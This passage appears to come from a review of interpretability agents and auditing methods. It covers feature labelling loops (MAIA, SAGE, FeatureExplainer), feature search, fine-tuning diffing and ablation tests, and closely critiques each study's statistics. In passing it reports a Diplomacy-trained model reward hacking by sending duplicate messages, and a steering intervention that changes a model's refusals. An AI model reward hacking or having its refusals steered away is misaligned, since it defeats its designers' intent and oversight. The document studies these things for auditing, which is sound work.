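MIT CSAIL also tested MAIA in a way that didn't require anyone to judge a label. They trained a classifier on computer-generated images of four dog breeds, each usually shown against one type of background. The test images had different backgrounds, so a classifier that relied on the background would fail. MAIA examined 50 of the classifier's neurons and kept 22 that it judged to respond to a single breed in any setting. A new classifier that used only those 22 neurons got 83.7% of the test images right, compared with 73.1% for the original. A standard statistical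 method for choosing 22 neurons reached 75.7%, and random choices from the same 50 averaged 70.5%. This is good evidence that MAIA's experiments found something true about the neurons, although sorting neurons into two classes is easier than labelling them.

### SAGE

SAGE applies a similar loop to SAE features in language models. Han and colleagues start with the ten passages on Neuronpedia that activate the feature most strongly. GPT-5 reads them and writes four explanations, at least one of which should concern what will not activate the feature. SAGE then tests all four in parallel. In each turn it does the following for every explanation that is still open:

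1. It writes a text that should activate the feature if the explanation is right.
2. It runs the text through the target model and the SAE, and records the activation.
3. It compares the activation with the prediction and decides what to do with the explanation.

SAGE accepts the explanation if the text activates the feature strongly, and rejects it if several texts fail to. If the result fits only partly, SAGE rewrites both the explanation and the test. If the result contradicts the prediction outright, SAGE keeps the explanation for now and tries a different text to find out why. Once SAGE has accepted or rejected every explanation, or run out of turns, GPT-5 reviews the evidence, asks for more tests if there are gaps, and combines the accepted explanations into a final label.

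A weakness of this procedure is that a text written to activate a feature can't show that the explanation is too broad. One feature from the last section had the one-shot label "English negative contractions using n't". A test sentence with "can't" would activate it and support the label. SAGE found the error only because it also tried "won't" and "don't", neither of which activated the feature. SAGE's final label describes a detector for the ending of "can't". The review step is meant to prompt tests like these two, and calls for at least two or three per explanation.

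Negative tests also helped with a feature whose one-shot label described synchronizing parallel parts of a program, especially with locks. SAGE found that locking commands in Python, C++ and Java activated the feature but "He turned the lock on the door" did not, so it added this limit to the label.

SAGE keeps several explanations open, so it can also accept more than one. It gave one feature two labels, the first for the word "amnesty" and the second for a few words containing "mst", such as "Armstrong", "hamstring" and "Darmstadt". The second label also lists similar words that don't activate the feature, including "hamster" and "Amsterdam". But this list mostly records the words SAGE tried, and it's unclear what it predicts about other words.

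#### Measured gains

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with the one-shot labels described in the last section, on 120 features. GPT-5 wrote the labels for both methods, so a better language model can't explain the difference. The researchers used two measures:

- **Generative accuracy** is the share of new sentences, written from the label alone, that activate the feature to at least half of its highest activation in the original ten passages.
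- **Predictive accuracy** is a version of the simulation score, calculated on passages that the explainer had not seen.

SAGE had higher generative accuracy than the one-shot labels in all twelve layers, with an average of 0.59 compared with 0.30. The largest gain was in layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, where the score rose from 0.12 to 0.67. The comparison used only ten features per layer, but SAGE would be very unlikely to score higher in all twelve layers if the methods were equally good.

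Predictive accuracy improved much less, from an average of 0.64 to 0.71, and didn't change in one layer. SAGE spends its turns writing text that should activate the feature, which is exactly what generative accuracy tests. A label can also leave something out without lowering its generative accuracy. If a feature responds to "can't" and to several unrelated words, the label "can't" could still get a perfect score. The predictive test uses passages with high, medium and low activation, so it is more likely to include the missing words. The smaller gain is probably the better guide to how much more of each feature SAGE explains.

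The number of explanations at the start matters little. Predictive accuracy was 0.648 with five, 0.664 with ten and 0.667 with fifteen.

### FeatureExplainer

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built FeatureExplainer as one half of InterpAgent, a system whose other half searches for features worth explaining. FeatureExplainer starts with one or more labels, such as a one-shot label. For each label, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that should not, and runs them all through the target model. It then scores the label on seven measures.

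Three of these take their names from the scores of Paulo and colleagues, namely detection, fuzzing and surprisal. The fourth uses a small model that represents texts as vectors to check whether the label is closer in meaning to the activating texts than to the controls. For the fifth, a language model rates from 0 to 10 how well the label fits the feature's top passages. The last two use only the activations. One is the p-value of a t-test, which measures how easily chance could explain the difference between the two groups of texts. The other is Cohen's $d$, the size of the difference:

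$$d = \frac{\bar a^{+} - \bar a^{-}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

Here $\bar a^{+}$ and $\bar a^{-}$ are the average activations on the activating texts and the controls, and $s_{\text{pooled}}$ is the typical spread within the groups. A value above 0.8 counts as large.

FeatureExplainer ranks the competing labels on each of seven measures and picks the label with the lowest average rank. The agent then looks at the measures on which that label did worst and writes a new label to fix the problem. For example, a poor detection score suggests that the label is too broad. The agent stops after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the best label stays the same, the average rank barely improves and new controls produce no further counterexamples.

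#### The French feature

The last section mentioned a feature that responds mainly to informal French but had a one-shot label about technology and troubleshooting. After four rounds, all four of the agent's revised labels included the informal French, though they still mentioned technology. The scores were as follows:

| Label | Average rank | Detection | Fuzzing | Cohen's $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
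| Revision 2 | 1.92 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 2.53 |
| Revision 1 | 2.28 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.24 |
| Revision 4 | 3.21 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.39 |
| Revision 3 | 3.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| One-shot | 4.07 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The one-shot label came last, with a $d$ of zero, which means it didn't separate the activating texts from the controls at all. The label was clearly missing French.

The order of the revised labels means much less. Revisions 2 and 3 have nearly the same meaning and wording, but one has a $d$ of 2.53 and the other has a $d$ of −0.72. The negative value means that the texts that should have activated the feature activated it less than the controls did. A test with 24 texts can evidently give very different results for what is effectively the same label.

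Revision 2 also ranks first only because of the fuzzing score, without which the first two revisions would tie. That score is questionable because it differs from the fuzzing test in the last section. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando describe marking one or two random tokens in each activating passage and counting how often a language model says those tokens are responsible for the activation. If the label is precise, the right answer will usually be no, so a vague label could easily score higher than a precise one.

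#### The polysemanticity flag

When two labels with different meanings both do well, and each beats the other on at least one measure, FeatureExplainer flags the feature as polysemantic and reports both labels. This is more honest than forcing a single label, but the flag is reliable only if the tests are hard enough to tell the labels apart.

The published example is a feature with two leading labels, one about code and equations and the other about medical research. Both got a perfect detection score, but the activations gave a $d$ of 13.07 for the code label and only 0.99 for the medical one, whose p-value of 0.064 is above the usual 0.05 threshold. The medical label remained a leading label because it did better on the language model's ratings. The feature may well be polysemantic, but the activations alone only weakly support the second meaning.

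### Does refinement beat one-shot labelling?

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's main result is that refinement usually produces a better label than one-shot labeling. They compared each one-shot label with the labels from up to four rounds of refinement, using the same language model for both. A refined label ranked first for 83% of features with Claude 4 Sonnet, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% with GPT-4o mini.

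These numbers are less impressive than they sound because the one-shot label competes against up to four refined labels. If all five were equally good, one of the refined labels would win 80% of the time by chance. Claude is the only model that beat 80%, and only just. Its one-shot label won for 10 of 60 features, against 12 expected by chance. A result at least that low would occur in about a third of such experiments even if refinement did nothing. With Gemini, the one-shot label won about 62 times out of 300, against 60 expected by chance.

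The paper's appendix shows how often the label from each round came first, as a percentage of features:

| Model and layer | Features | One-shot | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, layer 17 | 60 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 17 | 200 | 20.5 | 24.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 13 | 100 | 21.0 | 27.0 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 13.0 |
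| GPT-4o mini, layer 17 | 100 | 34.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, layer 13 | 1,500 | 39.1 | 9.1 | 17.6 | 16.2 | 18.1 |

For Claude and Gemini, all the shares are close to 20%. A chi-squared test, which measures how far counts depart from an expected pattern, shows no significant departure from five equal shares in any of the three rows (p = 0.88, 0.51 and 0.27). With GPT-4o mini, the one-shot label won far more often than any refined label, and the label from the first round won least often. This doesn't fit Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's statement that the improvement tends to appear in the first one or two rounds.

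The 80% benchmark is approximate because it assumes that the five labels are independent attempts of equal quality. The refined labels are often near copies of each other, as in the French example. If they were perfect copies and always got the same scores, they would count as one competitor and win 50% of the time by chance. The benchmark would also be lower if the loop stopped early for some features, because there would be fewer refined labels. But the French example shows that near copies can get very different scores, which moves the benchmark back towards 80%. The win rates for Claude and Gemini are therefore compatible with either no improvement or a modest one. For GPT-4o mini, refinement may have made the labels worse.

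A fair test would fix in advance which refined label to use, such as the last one, and compare it with the one-shot label on new texts. The refined label would then have a 50% chance of winning if refinement made no difference. Another option is to give one-shot labelling five attempts and use the same seven measures to choose among them. This would also be fairer on cost, since the loop makes 13 language model calls per feature instead of one and costs about 34 times as much, though that is still only about 0.6 cents per feature with GPT-4o mini.

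SAGE's results are stronger evidence for refinement because Han and colleagues compared one final label with one one-shot label, so SAGE had no advantage from extra entries. But in other studies, such as Haklay and colleagues' work on an agent for explaining circuits, the agent's final answers were no better than a one-shot system's. The loop clearly can correct a label, as it did for the French and "can't" features, but it is much less clear how often it does so.

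### The claims these loops support

MAIA, SAGE and FeatureExplainer all choose inputs and measure how active a neuron or feature is, which provides evidence for activation claims. This evidence can be causal in one sense, because if MAIA changes only the bow tie in an image and the activation drops, the bow tie was causing the activation. Han and colleagues similarly describe generative accuracy as a measure of an explanation's "causal validity", meaning that text written from the label activates the feature.

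Neither result shows how the feature affects the model's output, so neither supports a causal claim. FeatureExplainer has an optional steering test for this, but by default it leaves the result out of the ranking.

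## Finding the features worth examining

The agents in the last section started with a neuron or feature that somebody had already picked. An SAE has tens of thousands of features or more, so an agent that doesn't know what it is looking for first needs a shortlist. The methods in this section all make one by comparing different sets of prompts, two versions of a model, or different stages of training, and looking for whatever differs most. A person chooses what to compare, and a feature that is equally active on both sides will not make the list, however important it is.

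### FeatureFinder

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built FeatureFinder, the half of InterpAgent that searches for features. The user gives it a request in plain language, such as one for features that respond to Spanish, and a set of prompts sorted into labelled groups. FeatureFinder then does the following:

1. It runs each prompt through the target model and the SAE and fills a matrix $A$, in which $A_{ij}$ is the activation of feature $j$ on prompt $i$, reduced to one number per prompt.
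2. It rescales each prompt's activations and takes logarithms, so that a few very large values don't swamp the rest.
3. It compresses each prompt's activations to at most 200 numbers, links the prompt to its 15 nearest neighbours, and uses the links to sort the prompts into clusters.
4. For each feature, it tests whether activations are higher in one group of prompts than in the others.
5. It corrects the results for the number of features tested.
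6. It discards features with small differences and ranks the rest.
7. A language model screens the candidates and keeps those that are specific and relevant to the topic.

Step 4 uses the Wilcoxon rank-sum test. It pairs every prompt $i$ in group $g$ with every prompt $k$ outside it and counts how often the prompt in the group has the higher activation, with ties as half:

$$U_j = \sum_{i \in g}\sum_{k \notin g}\left(\mathbf{1}[A_{ij} > A_{kj}] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[A_{ij} = A_{kj}]\right)$$

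If the feature has nothing to do with the group, $U_j$ will be close to half the number of pairs.

Step 5 is necessary because so many tests produce false alarms. Among 50,000 features unrelated to the group, about 50 would have a p-value below 0.001 by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the p-values of all $D$ features from smallest to largest and adjusts the one in position $r$:

$$\tilde p_{(r)} = \min_{s \ge r} \frac{D}{s}\,p_{(s)}$$

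FeatureFinder keeps features with an adjusted value below 0.001, so on average at most about one in a thousand of them should be a false alarm.

The size filter in step 6 is lenient. It requires a Cohen's $d$ above 0.3, and if the activations followed bell curves, a feature at that threshold would be more active on a random prompt from the group than on a random prompt from outside it only 58% of the time. The language model therefore does most of the selection, as the counts for five language families show:

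| Language family | Share kept | Features kept after screening |
|---|---|---|
| Semitic | 0.2% | 6 of 3,394 |
| East Asian | 0.6% | 7 of 1,182 |
| Romance | 0.7% | 18 of 2,453 |
| Slavic | 1.4% | 8 of 571 |
| Germanic | 4.0% | 30 of 753 |

The correction in step 5 removes differences that arise by chance, but not real differences that are uninteresting. Arabic and Hebrew prompts differ from the others in script and punctuation as well as in language, which may be why so many features passed the tests. A judge this strict may also discard useful features, and the counts can't show how many.

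The features that survived were more active on prompts from their own category than on random ones, but this is a weak check because FeatureFinder had selected them for nearly the same difference. A better check used a small model whose training had set most of its connections to zero, which makes its neurons easier to interpret. Other researchers had spent about a day tracing how this model closes quotation marks in Python code and had identified four important neurons. FeatureFinder compared 16 kinds of Python syntax and found two of the four in under two minutes. One of the neurons it missed responds to both single and double quotes, so its activity didn't distinguish those two categories.

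#### How much it can find without labels

The clusters FeatureFinder produces in step 3 are a poor guide to groups that nobody has labelled. On 10,000 prompts in 20 languages, they matched the true languages better than the clusters from two standard methods did, scoring 0.315 compared with 0.130 and 0.118, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But with 17 languages and 200 prompts for each, the same settings produced 271 clusters and a score of 0.024. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando attribute the drop to the smaller sample.

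It is also unclear how FeatureFinder uses the clusters, because the paper's main text describes a test between labelled groups, while the appendix describes a test between clusters. A test between clusters would use the same activations to form the groups and to compare them, which makes p-values too small.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando say that FeatureFinder needs prompts with group labels and leave fully unsupervised discovery to future work. FeatureExplainer's instructions narrow the search further by having the agent abandon any feature that a language model judges unrelated to the user's topics. This suits an auditor who already suspects a particular problem. In one demonstration, the user requested a feature for hazardous content and mentioned explosives. But an auditor could miss a hidden goal if it involves a subject that nobody thought to write prompts about.

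### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Nobody has to choose a topic to compare two versions of a model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data, and an agent with access to the model before and after it can look for whatever changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this without an SAE. They ran both versions on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and subtracted the activations in the middle layer at each of the first five token positions $j$:

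$$\delta_j = h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_j^{\text{base}}$$

They then averaged $\delta_j$ over all the passages. The average difference $\bar\delta_j$ contained a lot of information about the fine-tuning, even though the web text had nothing to do with it. The researchers interpreted the difference by applying the logit lens and by using it to steer the fine-tuned model's answers to 20 unrelated requests. They also used Patchscope, which inserts the difference into a prompt that makes the model repeat words ("man → man", "hello → hello"), so that the model names the word that best matches the difference.

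Patchscope produced words such as "culinary" for a model trained on invented documents about baking cakes, and steering turned the model's answers into recipes. Steering a model that had learned to express a love of cats turned its joke about a barista and a quantum physicist into an offer of a "cozy cat coffee".

An agent running on GPT-5 received these results and had to describe what the fine-tuning had been for. It had no hints about the subject, but it could test its hypotheses by sending a limited number of prompts to both versions of the model. A grader model that knew the answer scored each description from 1 to 5. For a model trained on false facts, a 2 meant the agent had identified the topic, such as baking, and higher scores required specific facts, such as an instruction to bake cakes at 450 degrees.

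Of the 33 fine-tuned models, 20 had learned false facts, six had trained on harmful advice, six had learned a game in which they hide a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from sequences of numbers. The baseline agents saw ordinary answers to the same 20 requests and could only chat with the models.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
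| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The advantage in finding the general subject is large and convincing. According to the abstract, the agent is also over 30 times better at identifying specific details, a ratio that seems to come from the last column. One percent of 33 models is less than one model, so the 1% is probably a share of individual runs, in which case the ratio depends on one or two successes.

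The agent scored 82% without sending any prompts, so its own experiments added little. Its success came mostly from producing $\bar\delta$ and turning it into words. Identifying what a model was trained on is also easier than identifying its objective. Knowing that somebody trained a model on risky investment tips isn't enough to know what the model is trying to do.

### Why narrow fine-tuning is easy to read

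Minder and colleagues think that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every document in the training set is about cakes, the model can make better predictions by representing cakes all the time, even while it reads something else. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding part from the base model:

$$\tilde h = P h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{fine-tuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

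In all three models they tested, this made predictions worse on the fine-tuning documents. In two, it improved predictions on ordinary web text, as expected from overfitting. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, predictions on web text got slightly worse, but replacing unrelated directions had a similar effect.

Mixing in other text weakened the trace, as it should if the trace arises because all the documents share a subject. Adding one web passage for every ten fine-tuning documents reduced the trace substantially, and with equal amounts of web text and fine-tuning documents, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Two of the three models still learned the false facts almost as well. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest amount of web text reduced the trace to the baseline, but the model also learned the facts less well. A model can therefore learn what its trainers intended without leaving a trace that this method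 can detect.

The order and breadth of training also matter. When the researchers compared a fine-tuned chat model with the base model that preceded its chat training, the agent did about as well as before, even though the difference between the two models now included all the chat training. Chat training alone left little or no trace, while training on a single field, which is broader than training on a set of false facts, left a partial one.

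A goal that arises in ordinary training would come from a large and varied mixture of data, with no single subject for the model to represent constantly. The 91% success rate is therefore very weak evidence about the chance of finding such a goal. Minder and colleagues also warn that other research on narrowly fine-tuned models may not apply to models with broader training. This is a problem for auditing because model organisms are the main way to measure whether an auditor succeeds.

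### Comparing what two models write

An auditor without access to two models' internals can still compare their answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways to do this, both starting with the models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

In the baseline, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between each pair of answers. A program clusters similar differences, and Gemini summarises each cluster as a hypothesis, for example that one model gives shorter answers. The SAE method passes all the answers through a separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, and finds the SAE features that are active on one model's answers much more often than on the other's. Gemini then relabels these features and turns them into hypotheses.

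A judge model checked each hypothesis $h$ on $n = 500$ new prompts. For each pair of answers, it decided which model showed the behaviour more strongly, or neither. This gives a frequency and an accuracy:

$$f(h) = \frac{\text{pairs where the behaviour appears}}{n}, \qquad \text{acc}(h) = \frac{\text{pairs where it appears in the predicted model}}{\text{pairs where the behaviour appears}}$$

Earlier work had used a measure equivalent to $f(h)\,(2\,\text{acc}(h) - 1)$, which can give the same score to a rare but reliable difference and a common but unreliable one. For example, a behaviour that appears in 10% of pairs, always in the predicted model, scores 0.1. A behaviour that appears in every pair, but in the predicted model only 55% of the time, also scores 0.1.

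The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency in all three of Kempf and colleagues' comparisons. In a version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained on risky financial advice, both methods found harmful advice, which appeared in only 3.4% of pairs but always in the right model. Only the baseline found that the model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods found that the newer one used more tables. The baseline described this as presenting organised information, while the SAE method described the characters that make up a table.

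This result is consistent with the advantage that activation differences gave the agent of Minder and colleagues. The SAE here belongs to Llama, which only reads the answers as text, so its features describe only what the target models wrote. The third comparison shows this limitation. Researchers had fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B to assume that the user is a woman, and both methods missed the assumption and reported only side effects, such as shorter answers and more errors. A later check showed that the model never stated the assumption in its answers to these prompts. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it.

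### Following a training run

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful actions, is closer to the conditions in which an unplanned goal might arise. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-235B to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and sometimes betray each other. They wanted to know how the model's behaviour changed over 25 training steps.

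The researchers ran 900 game transcripts through Gemma 3 27B, which has an SAE with 262,000 features, and calculated how strongly each feature's activity in the player's own text correlated with the training step. A language model labelled the most strongly correlated features and rated how interesting each one was from 1 to 5. It then grouped those that scored at least 3 into Meta-Features, a step the researchers named Meta-Autointerp. For example, features for Napoleon and for aristocratic titles contributed to the hypothesis that the model being trained increasingly plays the role of an emperor. For comparison, language models also summarised the games in stages and proposed hypotheses from the summaries.

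#### Two user studies and an automated test

In the first user study, three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing their source. They judged whether each hypothesis was helpful and whether they could apply it clearly to new examples.

Yan and colleagues then tested whether the hypotheses were useful in practice. Judge models saw two short extracts, one from early in training and one from late, and had to say which came later, with and without the hypothesis. A second user study gave 32 volunteers the same task for 18 of the hypotheses. The last two columns show how many hypotheses significantly improved the judge models' answers, and how many raised the volunteers' accuracy at all:

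| Source of hypotheses | Rated helpful | Rated clear | Helped judge models | Helped volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.90 | 0.86 | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |
| Meta-Features | 0.85 | 0.83 | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |
| Single features | 0.63 | 0.72 | 9 of 20 | not tested |

The experts liked the hypotheses from summaries best, but five of the six that volunteers tried lowered the volunteers' accuracy. One reason may be that these hypotheses describe long-term strategy, which is hard to see in a short extract. Some Meta-Features failed for a similar reason. A hypothesis about foreign languages lowered accuracy by 28 points, and several of its pairs contained no foreign language.

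The results for individual hypotheses are rough. Volunteers gave 277 answers, and if that total includes the answers given without a hypothesis, as the design suggests, each hypothesis received about eight. Every published gain equals the accuracy minus 48%, so the gains seem to share one baseline, even though some pairs were probably easier than others. The automated test is also biased towards the hypotheses, because one extract in each pair came from a passage chosen to show the behaviour. But Yan and colleagues found about the same average gain when they chose both extracts at random.

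They also added ten Meta-Feature hypotheses to the instructions of an untrained model, and its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.65. They report ten games in each condition and a p-value of 0.006, but their test statistic matches twenty games per condition. With ten, the p-value would be just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

#### What the features revealed

In a second training run by Yan and colleagues, the model stopped improving. The rewards in the two runs separated at step 9, but from step 6 onward, 20 SAE features distinguished the runs. Most of the signal came from one feature, which tracked correct use of the command that ends a phase of the game. Only the successful model learned to use that command.

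Another feature was active when the successful model sent duplicate messages. The reward included 0.02 points for each message during the movement phases, so this was reward hacking, or earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. Investigating by hand, the researchers found that the model had also started writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. Keyword searches confirmed both patterns.

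## Testing whether a feature affects what the model does

A feature on a shortlist supports only an activation claim, even if its label is accurate. To learn whether the feature affects the model's output, an agent can change its activation while the model runs and compare the results. To support a behaviour claim, the agent then has to look for prompts that produce the predicted behaviour without intervention.

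### Changing the feature

To ablate feature $i$ of an SAE, the agent subtracts the feature's contribution from the activations at each token:

$$h' = h - z_i d_i$$

Here $z_i$ is how active the feature is on that token and $d_i$ is the feature's direction. Where the feature is inactive, $z_i$ is zero, so nothing changes. Steering, by contrast, can change text that would never activate the feature.

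Ablation shows whether the output depends on the feature in text that normally activates it, and steering shows whether increasing the feature's activation is enough to produce the output. The two tests can give different results. For example, if two features carry the same information, ablating either one alone may change nothing, while steering with either one may change the output a lot.

Suppose an agent is studying a feature labelled "text that recommends bottled water". The model answers 200 travel questions and recommends bottled water in 40% of its answers. When the agent ablates the feature, the share drops to 25%. The drop is consistent with the feature causing some of these recommendations, but it has several other possible explanations.

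One is that any disturbance of this size would have done the same. To check, the agent can ablate other features chosen at random. They should be about as active on the same prompts, since ablating an inactive feature does nothing and would make the comparison too easy. If $k$ of $m$ random features reduce the recommendations at least as much as the chosen feature does, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{m+1}$$

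so the agent needs at least 19 random features to get down to 0.05. Huang and colleagues relied on the same kind of control when they tested neuron labels.

The feature might also have a broader role than its label suggests, such as affecting all travel advice or all product recommendations. The agent can test this with matched prompts, such as a question about which steel bottle to buy, where the intervention should make no difference if the label is right. *Why did my model do that*, which uses only black-box methods to investigate the causes of odd model behaviour, found that editing the prompt or the environment was by far the most effective way to verify a hypothesis. It also warns that the effects of an edit can be hard to isolate. Replacing Paris with Delhi in a travel question changes the safety of the tap water, but it also changes the climate, the food and the kind of traveller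 who might be asking.

Ablation may also have made the answers shorter, vaguer or incoherent, so that they contain fewer recommendations of any kind. The agent can measure the length of the answers and check whether the model still answers unrelated questions correctly. These checks are most useful on text that activates the feature, because ablating an inactive feature can't damage the answers and the check will always pass.

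Finally, the agent may have tried many features and strengths and reported the best combination. It can avoid this problem by choosing the feature and strength on one set of prompts and measuring the effect on another. Using the same data for both is called circular analysis. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) took explicit steps to avoid it in *Propensity Inference*, which estimates how 12 factors in a model's environment affect its tendency towards unsanctioned behaviour.

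If the effect survives all these controls, the agent can claim that the feature affects the output on prompts like these, at this layer and strength. A null result is harder to interpret. The feature may have no effect, but other features may instead carry the same information, the SAE may have captured only part of what the model represents, or the model may have already used the information in an earlier layer. The agent can narrow this down by ablating related features together or ablating at an earlier layer.

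#### An intervention on refusals

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando used two of these controls in the safety demonstration mentioned in the last section. FeatureFinder compared safety-sensitive prompts with matched harmless ones and ranked the features by how stable they were when the prompts changed, so that a feature for one word would not rank first. The agent then transferred the top direction to the instruction-tuned version of the model, where intervening on it changed whether the model refused a safety-sensitive request. The intervention did not degrade the model's answers to harmless requests or weaken its refusal of an unrelated illicit request.

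This makes general damage an unlikely explanation. But the demonstration uses only one safety-sensitive prompt, so it doesn't show how often the intervention works. A test with random directions of the same size would also have shown how easily strong steering changes this model's refusals.

### A feature that predicted failure

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, describe a causal explanation that looked convincing until they tested it. They studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters, on indirect object identification. In this task, the model reads an unfinished sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary".

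A program wrote 300 such prompts, choosing the names, the place and one of eight objects at random. The model got 239 right and 61 wrong. For each of the 24,576 features in an SAE at layer 8, the researchers averaged the activation over the last three tokens of the prompt and compared failures with successes. They used the Holm correction, which is stricter than FeatureFinder's correction because it limits the chance of even one false positive. Still, 146 features passed, and 105 had an absolute Cohen's $d$ above 0.8.

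The strongest was feature 17,491, with a $d$ of 2.93. Its average activation was 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. Neuronpedia's label for it, which scored 96 out of 100, was about cryptographic keys. The researchers first interpreted this to mean that the words "the keys" activate a direction for cryptographic keys, which then interferes with the part of the model that identifies who received the object.

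The feature was nearly inactive unless the object was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that object (93.3%) and on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). The feature was active on 42 failures and three successes, the same counts as for the prompts with keys, so it was apparently active on every prompt that mentioned keys. Its activity is a good sign that the word is present, but adds little information about whether the model will fail when it is. The label is also too narrow, since none of these sentences are about cryptography.

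#### Three controls

**Ablation.** Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi subtracted the feature's contribution at every token of the 45 prompts with keys. Accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4% (from three correct answers to two). If the feature had caused the failures, accuracy should have risen towards the 92.5% on the other prompts. With 45 prompts, the true accuracy after ablation could be as high as about 15%, but that is still far below 92.5%.

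Accuracy on the other 255 prompts did not change, but this is weak evidence about side effects because the feature was almost never active on those prompts, so the ablation removed almost nothing. The researchers also didn't ablate random features as a control, but that control guards against false positives and matters less for a null result.

They conclude that the feature is not a sufficient cause of the failures, but strictly, ablation tests whether the failures depend on the feature. To test sufficiency, they would have had to add the feature's direction to prompts about a book or a ball and see whether the model began to fail. They also leave open that several features cause the failures together, or that the cause is in an earlier layer.

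**Raw activations.** The researchers then trained simple classifiers to predict failure, some from SAE features and one from the 768 numbers that the SAE takes as input. The scores are AUROCs on prompts held out from training:

| Input to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Feature 17,491 alone | 0.839 |
| 100 features with the largest $d$ | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 features | 0.933 |
| Raw activations | 0.929 |

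The SAE made the signal easier to name but didn't improve predictions of failure. A rule that predicts failure whenever the prompt contains "keys" would score 0.838 on these 300 prompts, so the feature in the first row predicts failure about as well as a word search. Comparing the feature with raw activations doesn't directly test causation, since a feature could cause failures without predicting them better than the activations do.

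Running the audit on random prompts from five seeds, including the original, gave failure rates of 75.0% to 93.3% on prompts with keys, with an average of 85.2%. The published 93.3% is the top of that range. The strongest feature also varied by seed. It was feature 17,491 only in the original run, and three other features ranked first across the other four runs.

Those three ranked second, third and fifth in the original run, and the whole top ten had a $d$ between 2.66 and 2.93. They may all be responding to the same word, in which case whichever one ranks first does so by chance. That would also help explain the failed ablation, because removing one would leave the others in place. Ablating the whole group would test this.

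When Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the prompts with keys, only five features still passed the test, down from 146. The largest $d$ fell to about 1.4, so most of what had looked like a general profile of failure came from one word.

The claim about behaviour held up. Because the program chose the object at random, the difference between 93.3% and 7.5% is good evidence that the word itself causes the failures. An agent that stopped at the first feature would have correctly identified a problem with "keys" but given an unsupported explanation for it.

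### Searching for prompts that show a behaviour

If the steered model recommends bottled water more often, the ordinary model might do the same on some prompts. An agent can guess such prompts and try them, or use an investigator model, which other researchers have trained to write prompts that produce a given behaviour.

One early approach was to train a language model on text with the tokens in reverse order, so that it would predict what came before a passage. Pfau, Infanger and colleagues, in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors using Reverse Language Models*, found that such a model could identify natural-language prompts for a specified output, and that it did better than gradient-based prompt search.

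In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) train a model to elicit behaviors from a target model, then improve it with reinforcement learning. Despite the title, their investigators write a single prompt and do not design experiments. The target was Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B, and the investigators were fine-tuned copies of it.

#### Training an investigator

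In the simplest version of the task, the investigator receives a piece of text $y$ and has to find a prompt $x$ that makes the target write exactly that text. If $p_m$ is the target's probability and $p_\theta$ the investigator's, training tries to maximise the average of

$$\log p_m(y \mid x) - \beta_1 \log p_\theta(x \mid y) + \beta_2 \log p_m(x)$$

The first term rewards prompts that work. The second rewards variety by lowering the score of prompts the investigator would write very often. The third rewards prompts that read like ordinary text, because the target assigns them high probability. If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are both 1, the best investigator writes each prompt $x$ with probability $p_m(x \mid y)$, the probability that $x$ came before the text $y$.

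Training has several stages:

1. The researchers run the target on a large set of prompts and record its answers. They then train the investigator to predict the prompt from the answer. This is the reverse model.
2. The investigator writes several prompts for each new text. Whichever prompt makes the text more likely becomes the preferred example in a pair, and a method called direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the investigator towards the preferred prompts.
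3. The researchers repeat the second stage, but subtract a penalty from the reward for prompts that earlier rounds already write often.

The first stage works because answering a prompt is much easier than guessing it from the answer, so the target can produce as many training examples as the researchers want. They used a million for this task. On its own, the reverse model writes prompts that are on the right subject but often fail to produce the exact text.

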